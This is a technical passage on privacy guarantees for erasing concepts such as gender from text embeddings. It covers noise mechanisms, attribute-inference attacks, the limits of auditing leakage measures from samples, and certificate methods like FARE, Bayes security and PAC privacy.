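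Noise can be effective despite its weak guarantee because the guarantee covers the worst way an encoder could store the concept. Suppose an encoder puts gender in a single number, which is +1 for women and −1 for men, and sets the rest to zero. At ε = 8 the noise has scale 0.25, and a probe that checks the sign of that number is right 99.1% of the time. If the encoder instead spreads gender evenly over 768 numbers, each +1/768 or −1/768, the two vectors are still 2 apart in L1 distance, so the same noise still gives ε = 8, but the best probe is right only about 56% of the time.

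Training an encoder with noise favors storing the task label in a concentrated form, because a concentrated signal survives the noise. It doesn't favor storing gender this way, except where gender helps to predict the label. This is probably why occupation survived and gender mostly didn't. But the guarantee doesn't prevent another encoder, with the same noise and the same ε, from making gender easy to read.

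The measured leakage may also be too low, because it comes from only one kind of probe.

A developer would need ε = 0.28 to guarantee that no probe exceeds 56.9%, and that takes 29 times as much noise as ε = 8. Since the guarantee applies to occupation too, it would limit balanced accuracy over the 28 occupations to 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for guessing. Plain accuracy on the biographies had already fallen from 78% at ε = 16 to 65% at ε = 8.

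### Attacks on newer embeddings

Later experiments confirm that the noise has to be in the released vector. *DP-Forward* (2023) adds noise while the model processes a text, and compares this with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy for its training set. An attacker tried to infer a film's genre from the vector of a review. DP-SGD reduced the attacker's success only moderately, because its guarantee covers only the training data. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that DP-Forward reduced attribute inference by 41%.

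Much of the recent work uses metric differential privacy, which lets the guarantee weaken as two vectors get further apart:

P(z|x) ≤ e^(ε · d(x,x′)) · P(z|x′),

where d is the distance between the vectors. At ε = 10, a concept that moves a vector by 0.1 is readable with at most 73.1% accuracy, but one that moves it by 1 may be readable with 99.995%.

Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, concentrate the noise on the numbers that encode a chosen concept. They train a mask to find those numbers by comparing sentences with copies from which they have deleted the sensitive words. They then attack the noisy vectors with a model that reconstructs the text. On clinical notes at ε = 10, it recovered these shares of the sensitive words:

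| | No noise | Equal noise on every number | Noise concentrated by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88.4% | 43.4% | 28.5% |
| Age | 58.5% | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| Disease | 70.4% | 23.3% | 18.3% |

These percentages aren't comparable with a probe's accuracy. A probe that only distinguishes between two sexes would be right about half the time by chance, so 28.5% doesn't mean that the vector hides the patient's sex. Tsai and colleagues also found that a simpler attack can do better against noise. On a set of general sentences at ε = 5, with the mask, the reconstruction model recovered 4.3% of the sensitive words, while a three-layer network that only predicts which words occur recovered 17.6%. Without noise, the three-layer network had been the weaker attack.

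Concentrating the noise also weakens the guarantee when it is measured in ordinary distance. If the mask is zero for a number, a constant of one millionth sets how much noise that number gets. Tsai and colleagues prove that the guarantees with and without the mask agree up to constant factors, but a constant this small means the factor can be as large as 1,000. A stated ε of 10 could then correspond to 10,000 for a concept stored in numbers that the mask missed.

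*PrivTune* (2025) tests larger models, including Llama-3 and Mistral-7B. The user's device runs the first few layers and sends noisy representations of the words to a server. On financial news with Llama-3, attribute inference succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with about 50% for an earlier system without such noise. The two systems had similar task accuracy.

PrivTune combines random noise with an optimised shift that makes each word's vector resemble others. In a test with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, attacks succeeded 79.8% of the time without protection, 11.8% with the noise alone, 12.6% with the shift alone and 8.8% with the full system. The shift stopped about as many attacks as the noise did, although it has no formal guarantee.

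The full system's guarantee also has a gap. *PrivTune* varies the amount of noise with each word's importance. When two words differ in importance, the ratio of their output probabilities grows without limit as the output moves away from both, so no finite ε covers the pair. *PrivTune* nevertheless states that the guarantee still holds.

A low score in tests like these may also come from a faulty attack. In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) re-examined experiments on models divided between a device and a server. They found that in one campaign only 4 of the 24 required probes had passed their calibration checks.

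Some methods release a rewritten text instead of a vector. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, tested six of them by showing an attacker an output and two candidate originals and asking which original it came from. They then calculated the smallest ε consistent with the attacker's success rate over 10,000 trials, which can't exceed 7.54 with that many trials. Two of the methods, ADePT and DP-BART, add noise to a vector and then decode it into text. When the attacker saw the text, the measured ε was close to zero for both, even when the stated ε was 1,000 or more. But when the attacker saw the noisy vectors, the measured ε for both approached 7.54 as the noise decreased.

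The decoder's output masked information that was still in the vector. With DP-BART, raising the stated ε from 1,000 to 2,500 put less noise in the vector, yet the text became harder to trace because the decoder produced memorised phrases instead. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to infer gender from Trustpilot reviews rewritten at stated ε values from 250 to 2,500. Methods that preserved more useful content generally protected gender less.

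## Can the measures be verified from samples alone?

Each of these tests looks for leaks that one particular attack can find. An outside auditor would also like to confirm that a stated limit on leakage holds, using only a sample of released vectors labelled with each person's concept value. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 vectors from women and 10,000 from men, and knows nothing about the mechanism.

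Suppose also that the eraser puts a marker in one in a million women's vectors and in no men's vectors. There is a 99% chance that no vector in the sample carries the marker, so that the sample looks the same as it would without it. But the marker makes the LDP and LIP parameters infinite, because its probability is one in a million for women and zero for men. If the eraser is otherwise perfect, the marker also raises the PML from zero to 1 bit, but it raises the mutual information from zero to only about 0.0000005 bits.

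After seeing no marker, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 women's vectors carry it, and likewise for men's. These upper limits restrict how much the marker can add to an average, but not the ratio of the two probabilities. The ratio also depends on how small the denominator is, and a sample gives no lower limit on the probability of an output that doesn't appear in it.

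### Verifying is as hard as breaking

Gilbert and McMillan studied this problem in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (2018) because companies were announcing differentially private systems without publishing the software. Their verifier can run a mechanism on any database as often as needed but sees only the outputs. A valid test must accept any mechanism that satisfies the privacy claim and reject any that misses it by more than a margin α, each with probability at least ⅔. It may give either answer for mechanisms in between.

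They found that most of the difficulty arises with a single pair of databases. An auditor of concept erasure faces the same problem, with two concept values in place of the two databases. Sorting the labelled vectors by gender gives independent draws from P(z|a) for each value, which is all their test uses. The results therefore carry over to LDP with respect to the concept. Gender has one pair of values to test, and 28 occupations have 378 pairs. LDP on inputs is harder to audit, because the auditor would have to submit chosen vectors to the mechanism and test every pair.

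Gilbert and McMillan proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test needs r vectors from each gender. For any eraser the test should reject, someone who knows how the eraser works can use the test to identify whether a batch of r vectors came from women or from men. They generate r more vectors from men and run the test on the two batches. The test will probably accept if the unknown batch also came from men, because the batches then have the same distribution, and will probably reject if it came from women.

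For the rare-disclosure release, 41 vectors are enough to identify the group with probability ⅔. For the eraser with the one-in-a-million marker, it takes about 405,000, so any valid test of pure LDP needs at least that many from each gender. Since the marker could be even rarer, no fixed number of samples is enough for such a test.

Gilbert and McMillan reach the same conclusion with mechanisms whose parameters are finite. Here is a version of their example at ε = 0.1:

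| | Marker in men's vectors | Marker in women's vectors | LDP parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound eraser | 0.905 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1 |
| Leaky eraser | 0.905 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion | 20.6 |

The erasers differ only in how often the marker appears for women. To tell them apart with the required reliability, the auditor needs at least 333 million women's vectors. Replacing the billion with a larger number raises both the required sample size and the leaky eraser's parameter, so no finite number of queries can verify pure differential privacy. Knowing the average output for each input doesn't help either, because a tiny change in the probabilities can create a huge ratio while barely moving the average.

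### What changes if the claim allows a small error

Approximate differential privacy, which tolerates an additive error δ, is verifiable if the number of possible outputs is finite. If each group's output distribution moves by at most α in total variation, the smallest valid δ for a fixed ε changes by at most (1 + e^ε)α. A rare marker can therefore add only a little to δ.

Gilbert and McMillan's test counts how often each output occurs in the two groups. For every output it subtracts e^ε times the frequency in one group from the frequency in the other, and then adds up the positive differences. It accepts if the total is below δ + α. With n possible outputs, it needs on the order of

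4n(1 + e^(2ε))/α²

samples per group to distinguish the claimed δ from one larger by 2α. For 1,000 outputs, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the formula gives about 89 million. Any test needs at least on the order of 1/α² samples, and its sample size must also grow almost in proportion to n, because the difference between the groups can be spread over many outputs that are each too rare to measure.

At ε = 0, the smallest valid δ is the total variation distance between the groups, so the test checks a limit on the best probe's balanced accuracy. By the formula, distinguishing 50% accuracy from 51% with 1,000 outputs takes 80 million samples per gender. Developers who use differential privacy usually want a much smaller δ, around 10^−8. If α has to be that small too, even a mechanism with two outputs needs on the order of 10^16 samples.

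### Why no estimator of ε can come with a guarantee

Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that an auditor who can't assume anything about the distributions also can't reliably estimate ε instead of testing a particular claim. Whatever error the auditor is willing to accept, there is a mechanism for which the estimate is off by more than that with a probability of, say, 99%. Gilbert and McMillan's verifier uses a fixed number of samples, whereas this theorem also covers estimators that decide as they go whether to draw more, provided they eventually stop.

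The proof needs only two inputs and two outputs, so the inputs can again be two concept values. Suppose that when the estimator is run on an eraser that never shows a marker, it nearly always stops within a million samples and returns 0.1. Now suppose the marker appears in one in a billion women's vectors and even less often in men's. A million samples will almost never include it, so the estimator will almost always stop and return 0.1 as before. But the true ε could be 5 or 500, depending on how much rarer the marker is among men.

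With finitely many outputs, an auditor who sampled indefinitely would eventually detect any violation of a stated ε, but no finite number of samples would let the auditor confirm that the claim was true.

### How many samples does maximal leakage need?

Maximal leakage averages over outputs, so a rare marker hardly affects it. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa and colleagues worked out how many samples it takes to estimate maximal leakage when there are finitely many outputs. Let θ be a lower limit on the probability of the rarest input that occurs. Up to logarithmic factors, the required number is

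(number of outputs)/θ.

The printed statement of their lower bound multiplies by θ, but the proof divides by it.

The number of outputs matters because estimating leakage can require counting unseen outputs. Suppose men's vectors are spread evenly over k outputs, while women's fall on only s of them, each with probability at least 1/k. The leakage factor is then 2 − s/k, so the auditor has to estimate s, even though some of those s outputs may be missing from the sample. Dividing by θ accounts for how few samples come from the rarest input. If θ is unknown, no number of samples is enough, because an input that has not yet occurred may behave differently from the rest.

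For a named concept, the inputs are the concept's values. Suppose an eraser replaces every vector with one of 1,000 representative vectors, or cells, and 10% of people have the rarer of two concept values. The basic ratio, the number of cells divided by the frequency of the rarer value, is 1,000/0.1 = 10,000. If the concept is perfectly erased and the vectors are evenly spread over the cells, a sample of 10,000 people contains about 1,000 with the rarer value, or one per cell. The cell frequencies in this group differ from those in the rest of the sample only by chance. Yet computing maximal leakage from the observed frequencies gives about 0.5 bits, as if some probe had a balanced accuracy of 71%. With a million people, the estimate falls to 0.06 bits, or a balanced accuracy of 52%.

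A guarantee requires more samples. The upper bound from Issa and colleagues gives 12.7 million samples for an estimate within 0.1 nats of the true value with 95% confidence. An error of 0.1 nats corresponds to the difference between balanced accuracies of 50% and 55.3%. Reducing the error to 0.01 nats would take about 1.1 billion samples.

These numbers are large mainly because the estimator has to avoid overstating the leakage. A certificate is valid as long as the leakage isn't understated, and the number of cells doesn't matter for that. In this example, 97,000 samples are enough for the estimate plus 0.1 nats to be a valid upper limit with 95% confidence. The limit may be weak because the estimator discards most of the sample, keeping about 1,200 vectors for each concept value. For a perfectly erased release, the limit would typically rule out only probes with a balanced accuracy above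 82%. Still, samples alone can provide a valid certificate here, which they can't do for LDP.

The leakage of every concept at once, L(X→Z), is much harder to estimate because θ then refers to the rarest original vector. With a million equally likely vectors, the basic ratio for 1,000 cells is a billion.

### Continuous vectors

When Z is a continuous vector, no two people in the sample have exactly the same output. Each output therefore appears in the sample with only one concept value, and the estimator returns about 1 bit for a two-valued concept. This is a valid upper limit, but such a concept can't leak more than 1 bit anyway.

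Sorting the vectors into 1,000 cells avoids this problem only if the developer releases the cell and nothing else. If the developer releases the full vector, the cell analysis is just another probe, because the data-processing inequality makes the leakage through the cells a lower bound on the total leakage.

*Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (Shi and Ma, 2025) proves a limit on how well an auditor can detect privacy violations without assumptions. The paper expresses a privacy claim as a curve that gives, for each false-alarm rate, the lowest miss rate that any test for telling two inputs apart can have. An auditor can limit its chance of rejecting a mechanism that satisfies the claim. But if that chance is at most 5%, there are mechanisms with severe violations that the auditor will accept about 95% of the time or more. This holds for any fixed sample size, even if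 the auditor only has to catch violations of a much weaker claim.

In an extreme example, an eraser outputs a 100-digit number, and a secret rule, chosen at random, assigns half of all such numbers to women and half to men. For each person, the eraser picks a random number from the half assigned to that person's gender. Anyone with the rule can read the gender with certainty, so I(A;Z) is a full bit. But in a sample of any realistic size all the numbers are different, so an auditor without the rule can't distinguish this eraser from one that picks numbers regardless of gender and leaks nothing. The problem therefore affects mutual information and maximal leakage as much as LDP, and it doesn't depend on rare outputs.

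Real erasers are unlikely to follow such a rule, and auditors can do more if they assume some smoothness. The main obstacle is then the number of dimensions. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (Askin, Dette and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to approximate the best possible one. It relies on a theorem that limits how far the classifier's error can be from the minimum, but only for samples above a size that depends on the unknown distribution. The limit also contains a constant for which the best bound the paper cites is about 4.86^d, where d is the number of dimensions. If this bound were exact, getting within one percentage point of the minimum with 95% confidence would take about 10^20 samples for 10 dimensions and about 10^1,061 for BERT's 768. The true requirement may be far lower, but nobody could base a certificate on this theorem.

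### What can an audit establish?

Auditors of differential privacy usually try to refute a claim. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the standard procedure as a game. The auditor tosses a coin to choose one of two neighbouring datasets, runs the mechanism on it and has a decoder guess from the output which dataset was used. The error rates over many rounds give a lower bound on the true ε at a stated confidence level. If this bound is above the developer's claimed ε, the claim is probably false. In an audit of concept erasure, the concept value replaces the coin toss and a probe replaces the decoder.

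Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 for the rare-disclosure release. In a sample of 10,000 people of each gender, about 100 of the women's outputs will disclose "female" and none of the men's will. With 95% confidence, the probability of that output is then at least 0.81% for women and at most 0.037% for men. The ratio is at least 22, so ε is at least 3.1, and the claim is false. The true ε is infinite, but an audit of this size could never show that, because even an output that occurred for every woman in the sample and no man would give a lower limit of only 7.9.

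A successful audit needs no assumptions about the mechanism. Lyu and colleagues' topic classifier was implausibly accurate, which amounted to a successful audit, although nobody had intended it as one.

An audit from October 2026 shows how strong a refutation can be and how easily an auditor can miss a violation. In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere tested PrivDPR, a published method for releasing artificial versions of networks while protecting each member's privacy. They ran PrivDPR's own code many times on pairs of networks that differed in one member, reduced every output to simple statistics, and looked for a threshold that separated the two inputs. They chose the threshold on one set of outputs and calculated the lower limit on ε from a fresh set, because reusing the first set would have invalidated the confidence level.

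D'Silva and colleagues found a violation of the claimed ε for every pair of networks they tried, artificial or real. The violations persisted when they restricted the test to non-empty, connected networks, a restriction that favoured the mechanism. But some statistics revealed a violation that others missed, so an auditor who had picked the wrong statistics might have found nothing. They state that an audit that finds no violation doesn't establish that a mechanism satisfies its guarantee.

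In *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) recommend statistical tests for finding bugs and mismatches between the code and the mathematics. They say that confidence in the guarantee should come from a proof, because differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every output, and tests can cover only some of them.

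### A bound based on a discriminator's error

Some erasure researchers have tried to turn a failed attack into an upper bound. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, present SCORE, a method that stops an image generator from producing a chosen concept, such as a celebrity's face. Here A records whether the prompt contains the concept, and Z is the generated image. A discriminator, which is a probe trained alongside the generator, tries to infer A from Z, while the generator learns to defeat it. Their theorem on residual leakage is

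I(A;Z) ≤ log( 1/(1 − 2e*) ),

where e* is the error rate of the best possible discriminator.

This formula is wrong. When the best discriminator can only guess, e* is ½ and the limit is infinite, although the true leakage is zero. When the discriminator is always right, the limit is zero, although the leakage is at its maximum. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which gives a lower limit on mutual information here, as if it gave an upper one. Another theorem in the paper, which uses the probabilities that the best discriminator assigns, does lead to a correct bound for a balanced concept:

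I(A;Z) ≤ 1 − 2e* bits.

If the best possible discriminator is wrong 49% of the time, at most 0.02 bits can leak.

The corrected bound still requires the best possible discriminator. A trained one can do no better on new images, so using its error rate can make the limit too low. Fu and colleagues try to solve this with a theorem that a real discriminator's training error is close to e* if the sample is large relative to the discriminator's complexity. But the standard result they cite compares a classifier's error on its training data with its error on new data, not with the error of better classifiers of a different kind.

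LEACE is a counterexample. Linear classifiers are simple enough for the theorem to apply with 400,000 biographies, so their failure to detect gender after LEACE would imply that almost no information about gender remains. Yet a neural-network probe could still predict gender almost perfectly.

### Is mutual information any easier to verify?

Whether a large enough sample can confirm a limit on leakage depends on the measure and on the type of output:

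| Measure, for a named concept | Finitely many outputs | Continuous vectors, no assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | yes | no |
| Maximal leakage | yes | no |
| Approximate LDP | yes | no |
| PML, LIP and pure LDP | no | no |

Small changes in the probabilities change the measures in the first three rows only slightly, so an accurate estimate of the probabilities gives an accurate estimate of the leakage. PML, LIP and pure LDP also cover the few people whom an average can overlook, so an output that the auditor has never seen can make them jump. Their sampling problem is therefore worse than mutual information's.

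Estimating maximal leakage takes about as much data as estimating mutual information. In the example with 1,000 cells, a million samples from a perfectly erased release would give an estimated mutual information of about 0.0005 nats and an estimated maximal leakage of about 0.04 nats. Although the mutual information figure is much smaller, it allows a probe with a balanced accuracy of about 52.6% for a concept value that 10% of people have, compared with 52.1% for the maximal leakage figure.

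For continuous vectors, the auditor must either know something about the mechanism or assume something about the distributions. Issa and colleagues recommend that designers choose mechanisms simple enough to analyse mathematically, rather than complicated ones that people only believe to be secure.

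## Which extra assumptions make a certificate checkable?

If an eraser releases continuous vectors, an auditor needs more than samples to certify it. The developer can supply what is missing in four ways: restrict the eraser to a few possible outputs, estimate the data distribution with a margin for error, add a known kind of noise, or run the eraser on many inputs and choose the noise based on the results. Each way rests on assumptions, which differ in who can check them.

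### A small set of outputs

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision tree as the eraser. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is older than 24, to sort people into at most 200 groups, called leaves. Everyone in a leaf gets the same output, a list of the leaf's typical values. Training normally picks the tests that best separate people by the task label, such as high or low income. FARE's training also favours tests that keep the two concept values evenly mixed in every leaf.

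The fairness goal was to limit the demographic parity distance of any classifier trained on the outputs. This distance is the gap between two groups in how often the classifier gives a positive answer. Its largest possible value is the total variation distance T, so bounding T from above also bounds the unfairness of every classifier and limits every probe's balanced accuracy to ½ + T/2.

With finitely many outputs, the best balanced accuracy is

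Σ P(z) · F(z)/2,

where F(z) is again the largest lift of output z. A sample can pin down each part of this sum. The training data give a confidence interval for how common each concept value is. A second set of people, who played no part in building the tree, gives an upper limit on F(z) for every leaf, based on the mix of concept values among the people who land there. These limits use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid at any sample size, and the procedure divides the permitted error among the leaves so that all the limits hold together. A third set of people shows how common each leaf is. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, then gives a limit on the whole sum. The three steps can fail with probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

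The procedure assumes that the people are drawn independently from the relevant population, that their concept labels are correct, and that the developer releases only the leaf's output. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the kind of probe. An auditor with a fresh labelled sample can repeat the calculation without the training data.

Jovanović and colleagues tested the method on US census records from 2014, with about 184,000 people in a California set and 1.6 million in a national one. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the concept was sex. A third dataset held about 218,000 health records, with age over 60 as the concept. The table gives some of their results on the income data. The last column shows each certificate converted into a limit on probes.

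| Priority | Maximum number of leaves | Task accuracy | Measured unfairness | Certified limit | Best probe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| Fairness | 8 | 77.3% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 52.1% |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8% | 30.3% | 65.2% |

The certificates in the first two rows are strong by the standards of this field. They rule out even probes that do only slightly better than chance, including ones nobody has built. The measured unfairness is much lower than the limit partly because it was measured on a classifier that predicts income, while the limit also covers one that predicts sex.

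On the health records, one tree had a measured unfairness of 26.2% and a certified limit of 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on its outputs, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some were clearly more unfair than the original classifier, but all stayed below the limit.

More leaves make the certificate looser, because each leaf then contains fewer people. Suppose an eraser removes a balanced concept perfectly, and the auditor has a million people for each of the three steps. By the formulas in *FARE*, the certificate would rule out probes with accuracy above about 51% if there were 10 equally common leaves, but only above about 58% if there were 1,000.

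The limits on F(z) also give a certificate for pointwise maximal leakage (PML), though Jovanović and colleagues don't mention this. PML is the logarithm of F(z), so the logarithm of the highest limit for any leaf bounds the PML of every output. Suppose there are 50 leaves and the auditor sees 1,000 people in each, evenly split between men and women. Then no output has a PML above about 0.1 nats, and nobody's sex can be inferred with more than about 55% certainty. This is consistent with the impossibility result for PML, because the limit is useful only if every leaf is common. A leaf that no one in the sample reached would make the limit trivial.

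The tree loses information, because fifty leaves can carry at most 5.6 bits, enough to identify one of 28 occupations but little else. *FARE* also used tables of personal data, where single columns such as education make natural tests, whereas the individual numbers in a BERT vector have no such meaning. Jovanović and colleagues also tried replacing the tree with clusters of similar vectors. On the census data, with up to 500 clusters, both the measured unfairness and the certificates were much worse than with the tree, because the clustering ignored the concept.

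### An estimated distribution with a margin for error

A developer who estimates the joint distribution of A and X can calculate any of the leakage measures, but the result describes the estimate, not the population. Diaz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms*, worked out how much the estimated leakage can differ from the true leakage. In their setting, the designer builds a mechanism from a sample and then applies it to new people, while the adversary knows the true distribution.

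Suppose the concept has K values, X has N values and the sample contains n people. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities add up to at most

r = √( 2(KN + log 1/δ) / n ).

Diaz and colleagues then proved limits on how much each measure can change when the distribution moves by r. The best probe's plain accuracy changes by at most r. The maximal leakage of the concept changes by at most 2r divided by the share of the rarest concept value in the sample, because a small group gives a poor estimate of P(z|a). All these errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

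The paper's method does not cover mutual information, because the formula for mutual information contains a term t log t, whose slope becomes infinite as t approaches zero. A small error in a rare event's probability can therefore have a disproportionate effect. The paper cites an earlier bound for mutual information that shrinks slightly more slowly, as log(n)/√n.

The margins are wide in practice. Suppose a developer has sorted texts into 1,000 types and labelled a million of them with gender. At 95% confidence, r is 0.063, so the best probe's true accuracy could be 6.3 percentage points higher than the calculated figure. Reducing this margin to one point would take about 40 million labelled texts. For maximal leakage, the margin is 0.25 nats if the genders are equally common. For a concept value that 10% of people have, the margin is 1.27 nats, which is more than a two-valued concept can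 leak.

In return, the margin holds for every mechanism at once, so the developer can design the eraser and calculate its leakage from the same sample, even if the eraser is a neural network that nobody can describe. *FARE*, by contrast, needs data from people whose data wasn't used to build the tree. However, X must have few possible values. No sample could cover all the possible values of a BERT vector, so the developer would have to sort texts into types, the auditor would have to accept that sorting, and the eraser could use only a text's type.

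Diaz and colleagues also propose uniform mechanisms, which meet a leakage limit for every distribution within r of the estimate. The best uniform mechanism is hard to find, but they prove that mechanisms designed for the estimate alone can approximate it.

For PML, the margin has a simple derivation. The PML of an output is log [max P(z|x) / P(z)], and if the mechanism is known, only P(z) depends on the data. When the distribution moves by r, at most r/2 of the probability shifts from some inputs to others, so P(z) falls by at most r/2 times max P(z|x). If the PML was at most ε under the estimate, max P(z|x) was at most e^ε · P(z). The true PML is therefore at most

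ε′ = ε − log( 1 − r·e^ε/2 ).

Grosse and colleagues prove this bound in their 2025 paper on empirical distributions and combine it with the sampling error. If a mechanism satisfies ε-PML under an estimate from n people, the probability that its true PML exceeds a larger limit ε′ is at most

δ = (2^N − 2) · exp( −2n(e^−ε − e^−ε′)² ).

The probability that the certificate's guarantee is false falls exponentially with the sample size n. Suppose X has two values, the developer designs for 0.1 nats and the certificate guarantees 0.2. With a sample of 500 people, the chance that the guarantee is false is at most 0.12%. With 1,000 people, it is less than one in a million. If X instead has 1,000 values, each a type of text, reaching the same one-in-a-million level takes about 48,000 people.

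This δ is the chance that the sample was unrepresentative, in which case the promised limit may fail for everyone. In rare disclosure, δ instead meant the share of people whom the release may expose. Gaussian noise also needs its own δ, and Grosse and colleagues combine the two risks into one number.

The framework also treats the mechanism's whole input, here X, as the secret. To protect only gender, the developer would need to know P(z|a) exactly, but in erasure the developer has only an estimate of it.

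In their tests on census columns, the advantage of PML over local differential privacy (LDP) at equal ε grew with the number of people in the sample. Suppose a two-valued secret is coded as −1 and +1, and 30% of the sample have the rarer value. To guarantee a PML of 0.5 nats with a failure probability of one in a billion, their formula for Laplace noise requires a scale of 2.60 with 10,000 people and 2.97 with 1,000. If the population share of the rarer value were known exactly, a scale of 2.42 would be enough. With 100 people, the margin of error is so wide that it includes a share of zero, and the scale has to be 4, as it does under LDP. PML needs less noise than LDP partly because it gives weaker protection at the same ε.

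Results for Gaussian noise were similar. Knowing the distribution allowed less noise than was needed for a version of LDP that may fail for a small share of outputs, but the reduction was smaller when one value was much more common than the other.

### Noise with a published formula

If the mechanism adds a stated kind of noise to vectors of limited size, the leakage bound follows from the definition, so a reader can check it without data. The reader can find a mistake in the proof, as happened with the Laplace noise on BERT vectors, and can compare the code with the proof. An outsider who sees only the released vectors still has to trust that the developer runs that code.

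Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, show how to turn such a bound into a limit on an attacker's success. They compare the error rate of the best possible attacker who sees the output with the error rate of the best guess without it. Bayes security, written β*, is the smallest value this ratio can take under any prior, meaning any assumption about how common each secret is. It is 1 if the output reveals nothing and 0 if some prior lets the attacker always be right. If the most common value has probability p, then

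attacker's success rate ≤ 1 − β*(1 − p).

The main theorem shows that the worst prior puts half the probability on each of the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart, so β* equals 1 minus the largest total variation distance between the output distributions of any two secrets. This bound is easy to derive when there are only two secrets, with probabilities p and 1 − p. For each output z, the attacker's error is the smaller of p·P(z|0) and (1 − p)·P(z|1), which is at least min(p, 1 − p) · min(P(z|0), P(z|1)). Summed over all outputs, the second factor is 1 minus the total variation distance.

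LDP with parameter ε guarantees that β* is at least 2/(1 + e^ε), and some mechanisms reach this bound. At ε = 1 the bound is 0.538, so the output can remove at most 46% of the attacker's errors. For a balanced concept this gives the same 73.1% limit as before, and for a concept value that 90% of people share, the success rate can rise from 90% to at most 94.6%. The limit is loose when a concept has many values. For 28 equally common occupations it is a success rate of 48%, whereas the direct LDP bound is 9.1%, because under the worst prior the attacker has already narrowed the choice to two occupations.

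To use Bayes security for erasure, a developer can treat the whole vector X as the secret. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that adding a step before or after the mechanism can't lower β*. In the chain A → X → Z, the step from A to X comes before the mechanism. The value of β* for vectors is therefore a lower bound for every concept, even if nobody knows how the concept relates to the vectors.

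With Gaussian noise, the total variation distance between the noisy versions of two inputs depends only on the distance between the inputs divided by the noise's standard deviation. If a developer scales every BERT vector to length 1, two vectors are at most 2 apart. Keeping the balanced accuracy of every probe for every two-valued concept to at most 60% then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3.9 in each of the 768 coordinates. This certificate is easy to check, but it preserves little of the information in the vector, because the added noise has a typical length of about 109.

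Bayes security also gives individuals a weaker guarantee than LDP does. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe both as games in which the attacker picks the two secrets. In the LDP game, the attacker also picks the most revealing output, whereas in the Bayes security game the output is random. Rare disclosure therefore has a β* of 0.99, which is close to perfect, even though it completely exposes 1% of people.

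If a person's vector X goes through two mechanisms with independent noise, the β* of the combined release is at least the product of the two separate values. If each value is 0.538, the combined β* is at least about 0.29. This rule holds for X but not for a named concept, and the same is true of adding ε values under LDP.

### Noise set by simulation

A proof needs the worst case over all inputs, which is often hard to calculate and may be far from anything that occurs. Xiao and Devadas (2023), in *PAC Privacy*, run the process on simulated inputs instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. They define the guarantee through a game in which someone draws X from a known data source D, runs the process and gives the output to an adversary who knows D and the process. The developer decides what counts as a successful attack, such as naming the person's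 gender. The process is private if no adversary, however powerful, can succeed with more than a stated probability.

Mutual information gives a limit on that probability for every kind of attack at once. Let p be the best success rate without the output and q the best success rate with it. By the data-processing inequality,

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ I(X;Z).

When p is 50%, limiting leakage to 0.01 bits keeps the success rate to at most 55.9%. For a secret with 100 equally likely values, 1 nat of leakage allows the success rate to rise from 1% to about 36%.

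The remaining task is to bound I(X;Z) without analysing the process. Suppose the process is deterministic and outputs one number whose variance over the data source is s². If the developer adds Gaussian noise with variance v,

I(X;Z) ≤ ½ log(1 + s²/v).

This holds because, among signals with the same variance, a Gaussian one carries the most information through Gaussian noise. Setting v = s²/(2B) therefore keeps the leakage below B nats. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), which applies the method to database queries, uses this rule.

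For a vector, Xiao and Devadas's algorithm draws many inputs from D, runs the process on each, calculates the directions in which the outputs vary, and adds more noise where they vary more. If each of 768 independent numbers has a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 1 bit requires noise with a standard deviation of about 24 in each. If the outputs vary only in 10 directions, a standard deviation of about 2.7 in each of those directions is enough. Differential privacy can't reduce its noise this way, because the noise has to cover inputs that the simulation would never produce.

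Simulation leaves some uncertainty about the variances. Xiao and Devadas prove that enough runs reduce it to any chosen level if the outputs have a known maximum length. Their theorem for this algorithm contains a constant whose value they don't give, so a developer can't calculate the confidence for a particular number of runs. A simpler algorithm, which also handles random processes, has an explicit formula for the confidence. It draws two inputs at a time, measures the average squared distance between their outputs, and adds a safety margin before setting the noise. For outputs of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, about 2,400 pairs give 95% confidence. This algorithm usually adds more noise than the first because it adds the same amount in every direction.

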